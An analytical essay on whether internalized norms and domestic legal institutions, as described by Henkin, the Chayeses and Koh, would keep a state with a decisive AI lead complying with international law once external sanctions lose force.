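# Whether internalized norms and legal identity would keep an AI-dominant state within international law

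## Why states keep international law, and what an AI lead would remove

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Much of it is set out in treaties, which bind the states that join them. The rest is custom, which consists of practices that states follow because they consider them obligatory. The rules cover subjects ranging from the use of force and diplomatic immunity to fishing quotas and air traffic. The system has obvious gaps compared with domestic law, and *Law for States* (2008) lists the usual ones: no central legislature, no hierarchy of courts that can settle what a rule means, and no authority above the states that can force them to comply.

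Even so, states mostly keep the rules. Louis Henkin, who worked in the US State Department before he taught law at Columbia University, wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nations "observe almost all principles of international law" and meet nearly all their obligations, with few lapses. He was thinking less of wars and crises than of routine business between governments, where officials apply many rules without anyone noticing. The field still quotes Henkin's sentence, and D'Amato thinks no other sentence about international law has lasted so well. He then asks what makes it true, if it is true.

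Some explanations of why states keep international law are based on what other states would do to a violator. Others are based on the officials, courts and beliefs that make a breach hard for a government at home. For most states there is little need to choose between these explanations, since the foreign and domestic pressures usually favor the same conduct. But if one state gained such an extreme lead in artificial intelligence (AI) that others could neither punish it nor withhold anything it needed, only the domestic pressures would remain, and much would depend on how strong they are.

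### Compliance, obedience and coincidence

Political scientists say that a state complies with a rule when its behaviour conforms to what the rule prescribes. This definition, which *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) takes from Oran Young, leaves out the state's motive.

Catch statistics can show that a country complies with a fishing treaty, but not why. Suppose a treaty caps a country's annual cod catch at 100,000 tonnes. If its fleet is too small to land more than 80,000, the country complies, but the treaty has changed nothing. With a bigger fleet, its ministers might hold the boats back because the neighbours would otherwise close their ports to them. Or they might do so because they regard the cap as binding and think a government should keep its promises. Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, reserves the word "obedience" for this last case, in which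 a state complies because it has accepted the rule as its own.

Henkin raised the example of the undefended border between the United States and Canada. Every day that American troops stay on their own side can be counted as an observance of international law, but it is hard to see what the law contributes when nobody in Washington wants to invade. For Simmons this is partly a problem of measurement. Calculating a compliance rate requires a count of the occasions on which a state might have broken a rule, and it is far from clear what that count would be. Researchers can measure compliance better with the decisions of international courts and panels, since a ruling often demands something precise of a particular state. But the governments that submit to such bodies tend to be the ones willing to make concessions, so the sample overstates compliance. Henkin's "almost all" is an experienced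 observer's judgement, which probably describes how states behave correctly but does not establish their motives.

Realists, who hold that power decides relations between states, can accept that states usually keep international law but take little comfort from it. Simmons recounts that Hans Morgenthau conceded that states had in most instances "scrupulously observed" international law for four hundred years, but attributed this to converging interests or prevailing power relations. Raymond Aron objected to judging the law by "peaceful periods and secondary problems". Henkin replied that realists wrongly set law against the national interest, because a government's interests include predictable neighbours and a stable order, which a breach puts at risk. This is a good answer for ordinary states, but it is weaker for a state that could get what it wants without its neighbours' goodwill, because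 the interest Henkin had in mind depends largely on how others behave in return.

Oona Hathaway, an American international lawyer, describes the post-1945 order as both a genuine revolution in norms that restrained power and a system sustained by the strategic interests of dominant states (interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*). If she is right, the postwar record alone cannot show how well the norms would restrain states without the support of those interests.

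### Costs from abroad and costs at home

External sanctions are the consequences that other states impose on a violator. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for law, but he still finds reasons for them to comply, which Thompson sums up as reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that a country that arrests foreign diplomats can expect others to stop protecting its own. Retaliation goes further, because the injured state sets out to punish the violator, for example with tariffs or asset freezes. Reputation affects how governments outside the dispute treat the violator, since they see an unreliable partner and offer worse terms next time, or none.

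Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call one common form of pressure "outcasting", which *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* describes as exclusion from the benefits of social cooperation and membership. Outcasting needs no world police because a group of states just stops sharing something the violator wants.

All of this assumes that other states can hurt the violator or that it needs something from them. Simmons mentions writers who think reputation matters most to new and developing countries, which have an interest in becoming known for respecting the rule of law. Reputation would matter least to a state so strong that others would partner with it whatever its record.

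A government that violates international law can face consequences at home. Legal advisers may refuse to clear an operation, and soldiers or civil servants may stall, leak or resign. Courts may block a measure that breaches a treaty if the treaty is part of domestic law. Legislators can withhold funding, and voters can turn against ministers who broke the country's commitments. Leaders may also be reluctant to violate the law because they think of themselves and their country as law-abiding. Theories differ on whether these people come to care about international law through the routine work of managing treaties, repeated legal argument that brings international rules into domestic law, or pressure to act as other states do.

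Breaking a treaty can harm a government at home for reasons unrelated to respect for law. Simmons notes that governments sometimes join a treaty because it solves a problem in their own politics. It may stop them from giving in to a well-organised lobby, or let them blame an outside tribunal for an unpopular concession. A government that breaks such a treaty loses a tool it wanted.

Classifying the consequences of a breach as internal or external takes some care. For example, exporters who expect foreign tariffs will campaign against a breach. Their campaign looks like domestic politics, but it belongs with external sanctions because it would end if the prospect of tariffs did. Internal consequences are those a government would still face if no other state reacted.

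### The AI-dominant state

A state is AI-dominant if its lead in AI is so large that no other state or coalition can seriously harm it. No such state exists yet. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney works out how one would affect treaties.

Delaney starts from James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight. War is wasteful, so two states that agree on their chances of winning would both do better to divide the stakes according to those chances than to fight. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, Weakville can hand over 80% of the expected spoils, and both avoid the damage of a war. Such bargains fail when each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or when one side cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain later. Delaney thinks this commitment problem is especially severe for artificial superintelligence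 (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

Delaney argues that a country keeps a treaty only if breaking it would harm its interests, mainly because other countries would ostracise it and offer it worse trade and military cooperation. The first country to build ASI may gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, field weapons that nobody can match, or disable its rivals' ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Delaney puts the chance of such an advantage above 50% if one country develops ASI on its own. By definition, other countries could not meaningfully constrain a country with that advantage, so they could not hold it to its earlier agreements. Because rivals can foresee this, a promise of future restraint gives them little assurance, and some may prefer to strike first.

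The argument is sound for external sanctions, since it follows from what "decisive" means. But "nobody can constrain this state" implies "nobody can rely on its promises" only if nothing inside the country would hold it to its word. Delaney writes of rivals having to depend on an adversary's "goodwill", a loose term for things as different as a legal adviser's veto, a court order and a president's self-image. He does look for substitutes, suggesting that much better lie detection might show that leaders mean what they sign, and that an ASI might itself be unwilling to help its own country disempower others.

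His 50% is open to dispute. One reader of the essay, who had looked into the question at some length, put the figure below 10%, mainly because it is hard to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, and it would have to be extremely rapid or discontinuous, because rivals could match a gradual one with projects of their own. Rivals who saw the advantage coming could also try to stop the project first.

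The routes to dominance would not all remove the same consequences of breaking international law. A state that could disarm its rivals would have no retaliation to fear, but it might still need their markets, minerals and scientists. Only a state whose economy had also outgrown the rest of the world's could lose other states' cooperation without much harm.

Evidence from late 2026 gives some reason to take large AI leads seriously. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Theaper's estimate is the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times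 as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to stay far behind it until at least 2028. The gap in chip production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Such a lead could also widen if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The evaluation group METR studied this for 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

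None of this amounts to dominance. Doubled progress is not obviously the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman require, and a rival whose research sped up as much would not fall further behind in relative terms. Lorica also notes that the measured acceleration drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026) describes a boom in electricity supply that could help China narrow the gap. How much freedom from punishment a state gains from an AI lead depends on the size of that lead.

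It also matters whether a company or a government holds the lead. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, the Chinese site belongs to Huawei, and METR studied a private company. A government that wanted to use such a lead against other states would first have to gain control of it through contract, legislation or seizure.

### A condition for compliance

A simple inequality shows how the costs fit together. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities. Let *b* be what a state gains from a breach. Let *r* be the reciprocal benefits it would lose, *s* the cost of retaliation and a damaged reputation, and *n* the internal cost. The state complies when

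*r* + *s* + *n* ≥ *b*.

If a tempting breach has *b* = 7, with *r* = 4, *s* = 3 and *n* = 3, the costs total 10 and the state complies. If the same state gains complete AI dominance, *r* and *s* fall to zero. Only the internal cost of 3 remains, so the state commits the breach. It would still refuse a minor breach worth 2. The table adds two further cases.

| Situation | *r* | *s* | *n* | Total cost | *b* | Result |
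|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state, large breach | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 | complies |
| Same state with no internal cost | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | complies |
| Partial AI lead, large breach | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | breaks the rule |
| AI-dominant state, large breach | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | breaks the rule |
| AI-dominant state, small breach | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | complies |

The ordinary state complies whether its internal restraint, *n*, is 3 or 0, because the external restraints, *r* and *s*, are enough by themselves. Its good record would look the same either way, so Henkin's observation, even if entirely correct, is not enough to predict how an AI-dominant state would behave. Cases in which other states could not or did not punish a violator are much better evidence. Even a partial lead matters, because with *n* at 3, a state gains from the large breach as soon as *r* and *s* together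 drop below 4. It could become unreliable on big questions while others could still hurt it a little.

The inequality is a simplification, because *b*, the gain from a breach, would probably rise as *r* and *s* fell. A state with overwhelming capabilities could seize territory or break into foreign networks more easily. Obedience in Koh's sense also fits awkwardly into the inequality. An official who has accepted a rule as her own may never offer her minister the breach as an option, so nobody weighs the gain against the consequences.

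There is also reason to doubt that *n* would stay constant. It may shrink over time once breaches go unpunished. AI could also reduce it more directly. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI strong enough to give a state its advantage abroad would give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain. Those checks are a large part of what deters a breach. It remains unclear how large *n* is in a real government and how much of it would survive once *r* and *s* were gone.

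## Compliance as treaty management: the Chayes model

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, expanded the argument into a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They were writing about politically important treaties on security, trade and the environment, in which governments jointly regulate something over many years, such as missile numbers or ozone-destroying chemicals.

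The Chayeses thought that when a country falls short under such a treaty, its government has seldom decided to cheat. More often, the rule was unclear, or the country lacked the means or time to carry it out. They therefore thought the other members should treat the shortfall as a shared problem to solve, which is why political scientists call this the managerial model.

### A propensity to comply

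The model assumes that states have a general propensity to comply. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption. They know of no evidence for Henkin's claim that almost all nations probably observe almost all of international law almost all of the time, and such evidence would be hard to collect. Iraq, for example, always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no agreed way to score that record. The realist claim that states break their word whenever it pays is equally untestable, because an analyst can nearly always find some interest that compliance served.

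They therefore choose the assumption that is more useful for improving compliance. Someone who makes the realist assumption will try to change a state's incentives, which in practice means sanctions. These are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Someone who assumes that states are broadly willing to comply will look for other causes of noncompliance. This is a sensible way for treaty drafters to choose a working assumption, but it helps little in predicting how a state would behave in a position no state has ever held.

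They find the assumption plausible for three reasons. One is that senior officials have too little time to reconsider every treaty whenever it becomes inconvenient, so they follow the established rule unless they have convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Large organisations also run on standard procedures, and once a treaty is among them, the organisation complies unless someone intervenes. Opponents inside the government usually argue about what the treaty means, since an official who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

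They also point to states' interests. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so it should suit them at least roughly, and negotiation can change what a government takes its interests to be. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear its draft position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several others. Some of the officials who work on such a text will later have to administer it, and they may become attached to it. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec noticed a similar attachment in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). For most of its first decade, the people at its meetings were largely those who had drafted it, and they found it personally embarrassing to break their own rules.

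Finally, people generally think they ought to obey the law, and treaties are law. Chayes and Chayes think the best circumstantial evidence of this sense of obligation is the care governments take in drafting treaties. Foreign ministries would be unlikely to spend years wording a treaty if they did not expect it to constrain anyone.

Their main illustration is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Had the Soviet Union built such defences with no treaty in force, the United States would have responded in some limited military or political way. Had it built them in breach of the treaty, the United States would have reacted with hostility in every area of relations. The example shows that a legal promise changes how others see an act, but the penalty for the breach here is American anger, which is an external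 sanction.

### Why states fall short

Ambiguity is the cause of non-compliance that lawyers know best. GATT prohibited import quotas, for example, but American steelmakers were pressing the Nixon administration to limit Japanese imports. The administration's trade lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers promised to sell less. The United States imposed no official quota, though the producers had reason to expect one if they refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules.

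Other failures to comply come from limited capacity. Any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but one that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes legislation, inspectors and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help.

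Some apparent violations are a matter of timing. The 1985 ozone convention contained no limits, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut by 2000, and by 1990 the members had agreed on a complete phase-out. An observer who checks a country's record early in such a process may mistake slow progress for a refusal to comply.

Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes violate treaties deliberately, and that some governments have joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them, but they consider such cases infrequent. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. The number may be small because governments rarely accept commitments that are likely to become inconvenient.

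### The tools of management

Treaty management usually begins with each member reporting data on its own conduct. States have done this rather badly, and their partners tend to forgive them unless the treaty depends on the data. Self-reporting also invites flattering answers. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that under the International Health Regulations, governments assess their own readiness for epidemics, and critics routinely question these assessments because governments can manipulate them. Outside experts can evaluate a country separately, but only if it volunteers.

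Verification lets the other members check the reports, for example with satellites or inspectors. Antonia Chayes explains in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that it has to deter a state that is thinking of cheating and reassure one that is complying. She thought it had done both during the Cold War, though on a very limited basis, and that neither deterrence nor reassurance could be fully relied on after the attacks of September 2001. Detection can discourage cheating even without sanctions, because a violation that others discover quickly is often worth less to the violator.

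In a review, the members or the treaty organisation examine each country's overall performance and discuss how to improve it. Dispute settlement deals with unclear rules. Few treaties give a court compulsory power to interpret them, but some leave interpretation to one of their own bodies. The International Monetary Fund's governing board used such a power to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. The remedy for states that lack the capacity to comply is technical and financial help. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members committed to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra compliance costs.

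These steps lead to what Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning", in which a government suspected of a breach has to explain itself and its partners examine the explanation. If the rule was unclear, the partners clarify it, and if the government lacked money, they offer some. A government that is still in breach eventually runs out of excuses and must either conform or openly defy the rule, a position Chayes and Chayes say is very uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

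Their example is a radar station the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. This one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Moscow maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

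Argument alone probably did not achieve this, since Washington had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Argument alone probably doesn't explain Japan's 1989 decision to accept a ban on the ivory trade either. A Japanese official said the aim was to avoid isolation, but the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and the treaty's members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Both governments had something to lose abroad if they did not give way.

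The 1995 book explains why states would care so much about their partners' opinion. Sovereignty traditionally means a state's freedom to act independently. The "new sovereignty" consists of "membership in reasonably good standing" in the organisations and treaties through which states now conduct their affairs. A state outside them might be free to act independently, but it would have little say in matters that affect it.

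Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, admired the book but distrusted its reliance on experts. The book recommends that international organisations shield the domestic offices that deal with a treaty from their own government's central foreign-policy authorities. Perez, who had worked in the State Department's legal office, objected that the experts in these offices have little connection with the public whose consent makes a policy legitimate. He also doubted that the fear of being caught in a lie works as strongly in every culture as the book supposes. His first objection matters for compliance too, because a determined leader may find it easy to overrule an office with little public support.

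### The depth objection

The best-known reply is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is generally high and that states seldom enforce treaties, but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, finds about as few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

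Governments avoid negotiating treaties that members will constantly break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a cod quota has no depth for a country whose fleet is too small to exceed it.

An example with invented numbers shows why depth matters. Two countries each gain 10 a year from a shallow trade agreement, and either could gain an extra 15 by cheating before the other suspended the agreement. At a discount factor of 0.95, a one-year suspension would deprive the cheater of benefits worth 9.5 today, which is too little to deter cheating. A two-year suspension would raise the loss to about 18.5, which is enough. In deeper agreements the yearly benefit is larger, but the gain from cheating grows faster.

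| Agreement | Yearly benefit to each side | One-off gain from cheating | Suspension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 10 | 15 | 2 years |
| Deep | 40 | 400 | 15 years |
| Very deep | 50 | 1,000 | even permanent suspension is too weak |

Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a more careful model, in which both countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% requires the threat of a punishment lasting two periods. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%.

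They then look at how deep real treaties were. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. Its successor left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the reductions under the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. When trade cooperation deepened, though, enforcement became stronger. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT, adopts rulings and authorises retaliation unless all members object.

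Ambiguity and weak capacity also fail to explain some important violations. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but its members knowingly built ships well over the limits. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, against a maximum of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% bigger than announced.

Both sides cite oil tankers, which are a harder case. From 1954 an international agency tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little success, because nobody could watch every captain. In 1978 it required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance rose to almost 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing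 its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a penalty has little effect unless someone can detect the violation.

The objection also has limits. The nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system they were meant to restrain was disappearing. That is reasonable, but it removes the cases that most challenge their argument. They also concede that new ideas, technology, prices and domestic political change have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their argument shows that a high compliance rate is poor evidence for deep cooperation without punishment, but it doesn't rule out such cooperation.

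### Evidence from 224 studies

In 2022, after ten years of work, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the lead author's account, published by Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. The main statistical analysis used the 82 better studies.

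*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance did so consistently. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The team had planned in its protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, to compare treaties by enforcement, so the result is less likely to have come from searching the data for a pattern.

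This counts against the managerial model, because oversight and transparency are among its main tools, but it is not decisive. The review measured whether treaties achieved their aims, and a treaty can fail at that even if everyone complies. Members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. States that accept an enforcement clause may also already be more serious about the problem. Finally, the review compared four mechanisms, which did not include the technical and financial help that the model prescribes for weak states.

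Studies found larger treaty effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments, which might support Chayes and Chayes's claim that states discover their interests while bargaining. But governments may also sign when they are about to change course anyway, as many did with ozone-destroying chemicals.

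### An AI-dominant member

An AI-dominant state would have few of the problems that treaty management solves well. Its AI systems could estimate emissions, screen exports and prepare every report on time, so it could hardly blame violations on a lack of capacity. Some delays would also be shorter, although replacing power stations would still take years. Most of its remaining violations would be deliberate, and the Chayes model offers little beyond persuasion for dealing with those.

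Some rules would still be unclear, and the state could interpret them as it liked. The Reagan administration came close to this in the 1980s, when it wanted to develop missile defences in space and Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every test against detailed rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied them conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. They doubt that Washington would have accepted similar Soviet tests on those terms. If the United States interpreted a treaty so freely while facing a nuclear rival, a state without rivals would probably go further.

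In an AI-dominant state, following treaties by routine would still save effort, and most officials would go on applying most treaties. But saving effort is a reason to comply only until there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed, and an overwhelming lead in AI would be a very large change. Leaders would have good reason to reconsider at least the treaties that restrict them most.

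Many of those treaties would contain concessions that the state made when it still needed partners. Chayes and Chayes recognise that a government may later want to escape such concessions. They answer that it must consider that others now expect it to comply. That answer is weak if the state loses nothing by disappointing them. New treaties would fit the state's interests better because it could largely dictate them. It might then have an excellent compliance record for the reason Downs and colleagues give: its treaties would require little that it did not already want to do.

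The new sovereignty would also lose much of its force. Good standing matters to a state that needs foreign markets, loans or allies, and an AI-dominant state might need none of them. Other governments could still demand reasons for its conduct, but they could do little if the reasons were bad. The book mentions domestic audiences as well as foreign ones, and a legislature or the press could keep demanding them. The managerial model explains little about when they would succeed, and Koh criticises it for neglecting how international rules become part of domestic law.

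The treaties most likely to survive are those that the state gains almost nothing by breaking. Even the most powerful country wants its aircraft and foreign ones to follow the same safety procedures, so it would have no reason to leave a working system of technical standards. Duties that take little effort, such as sharing weather data, would probably continue out of habit. Some environmental treaties might also survive. Chayes and Chayes, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a state will keep contributing to a shared benefit if it gains more from its share than it gives up, even when others stop contributing. A large country that wants to protect its population from ultraviolet radiation has reason to preserve the ozone layer whatever its neighbours do.

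Deep treaties are much less safe. In the example above, suspension would no longer hurt the dominant state, so only the loss at home would deter it. If that loss were 20, the state would keep the shallow agreement, where it would gain 15 by cheating, and break the deep one, where it would gain 400. The most vulnerable commitments would be tariff cuts it had traded for access to foreign markets, limits on weapons in which it leads, and any agreement to restrain its AI development or open it to inspectors.

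An AI-dominant state might be able to leave its treaties without violating them. The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed either side to withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and Chayes and Chayes do not count a lawful withdrawal as a breach. In the 1980s the Reagan administration chose to reinterpret the ABM Treaty rather than leave it, because leaving would have caused more trouble in domestic politics. In 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed, the United States used the withdrawal clause to leave the treaty.

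## Koh's transnational legal process: how outside rules become domestic ones

Harold Koh thinks the Chayeses described only half of what keeps states within the law. Their model covers how governments deal with each other, which he calls the "horizontal" story. Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, accepts that story but finds it bleak for human rights, where most rules are declarations and few bodies can enforce them. He adds a "vertical" story, in which campaigners, officials, legislators and judges bring an international rule into a country's own law and habits. He calls this transnational legal process. Koh has taken part in it both outside and inside government. He sued the US government on behalf of Haitian refugees while he was a Yale professor, and he was the State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013.

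Koh's example of obedience is a driver who keeps to the speed limit when no police are around, and he thinks most ordinary laws depend on such people. An AI-dominant state would likewise have no one able to enforce international law against it, so it matters a great deal whether Koh is right about how states acquire the habit of obeying.

### How a rule gets in

The process has three phases. In the first, interaction, someone draws a government into an argument about an international rule, in a forum that can declare what the rule requires. The forum may be a court, a legislature, a treaty body or a UN committee. In the second, interpretation, the forum decides what the rule means for the case at hand. In the third, internalization, the winning side tries to get that interpretation into the government's own laws and procedures, so that officials follow it next time without another dispute.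 Koh expects this to take many rounds.

The campaign against landmines shows who takes part in this process. At the end of 1991, a group of activists met in Washington and decided to form the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Koh calls such people norm entrepreneurs, meaning private individuals or groups who mobilise support for a new international rule. Senator Patrick Leahy became their governmental sponsor, an official who uses a public position to promote the rule, and in 1992 Congress passed his one-year ban on American exports of mines. The campaign grew into an issue network of charities, officials and experts in many countries. When talks at the UN went slowly, the network and some friendly governments set up their own negotiations in Ottawa, which produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Courts, treaty bodies, legislatures and scholars then work out what such a rule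 means, and Koh calls them an interpretive community.

More than 120 countries soon signed. The United States declined, but it stopped selling mines and raised its spending on mine clearance to at least $100 million a year. It also promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and to sign the treaty by 2006.

Koh distinguishes three kinds of internalization. Internalization is social when a rule has so much public legitimacy that people generally follow it, political when a country's leaders accept the rule and argue for it as policy, and legal when the rule enters domestic law through a statute, a court judgment or an executive decision. The three can happen in any order. The United States helped draft the Genocide Convention and signed it in 1948, but the Senate did not ratify it until the 1980s, long after the public had accepted the norm. Courts acted first on torture,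 and from 1980 American judges allowed foreign victims to sue their torturers under an eighteenth-century statute. Congress relied on those rulings when it passed a law for torture victims in the early 1990s, and the work on that law helped persuade sceptical officials to accept the UN Torture Convention.

American judges can bring international law into domestic law in several ways. Koh (2006), in *Why Transnational Law Matters*, mentions a rule from 1804 that courts should read an ambiguous statute so that it does not conflict with international law. The rule applies only when a statute is ambiguous, and Congress can always write a clear one.

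Domestic law can also keep an international rule out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In 2008 the Supreme Court sided with Texas despite the president's instruction, because Congress had never made such judgments binding in American courts.

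Koh expects a government to follow an outside rule routinely once the rule has become part of domestic law. His best illustration is a boat the Coast Guard stopped in 1992. A presidential proclamation had extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve in 1988. In 1992 the government began stopping Haitian refugees on the high seas and returning them to Haiti without a hearing, while those who reached American waters got one. That November the Coast Guard stopped the boat ten miles off Florida and prepared to return its passengers. Then a senior Justice Department official learned of the department's legal opinion on the twelve-mile limit. After consulting the lawyers, the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore.

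No foreign government would have punished the United States for returning one more boat, so this is an unusually clear example of internal restraint. The rule was also very easy to follow, because it meant giving hearings to the people on one boat and no senior politician had a stake in the outcome.

Koh accepts that pressure plays a part in internalization. He compares the process to seatbelts, which Americans first wore because the police issued tickets and insurers offered rewards. People later came to see buckling up as something a law-abiding person does, and carmakers installed alarms to remind those who forgot. His best example among states is South Africa, which spent years under heavy foreign pressure before it wrote human rights into its own constitutional order. In both cases outside penalties came early. An AI-dominant state would keep whatever habits it had already acquired,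 but other governments would have no penalties to start the process for a new rule, such as one on AI weapons, so the pressure would have to come from the state's own citizens.

### The fight over the ABM Treaty

The dispute over the ABM Treaty, which Koh discussed in his 1997 article *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?*, is his most relevant example for a dominant state. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty to make room for its missile defence programme. Under this reading, the ban on development and testing did not apply to lasers and other technologies based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the new reading by citing the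 classified negotiating record.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, and other former officials who had worked on it publicly rejected the new reading. Arms control groups campaigned against it, and allied governments protested. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the programme would keep to the traditional reading for the time being, although he maintained that the new one was legally justified.

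The campaigners found their governmental sponsor in Sam Nunn, a Democrat who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987. Nunn went through the negotiating record and told the Senate that it did not support the administration's reading. Congress then gave the argument legal force. Late in 1987 it withheld money for tests that the traditional reading prohibited. In 1988, when the Senate approved a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, it attached the condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time of approval, so a later administration could not reinterpret it on its own. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally restored the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty.

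Koh sees this as a case of domestic institutions bringing a superpower back to a rule that its president wanted to escape. The withheld money is good evidence for him because it bound an administration that had not changed its mind. The restoration in 1993 is weaker evidence because by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new administration from the other party had little interest in weapons in space. The United States had also faced external pressure, since its allies had objected and, until the end of the Cold War, Moscow could have answered American tests with more missiles. Some senators probably defended the treaty because they feared an arms race, and their votes can't be told apart from those of senators who cared about the law.

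In 1999, after Koh's article appeared, Congress voted by large majorities to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice under the withdrawal clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case without ruling on that question. Russia called the decision a mistake and renounced another arms treaty, which had never come into force.

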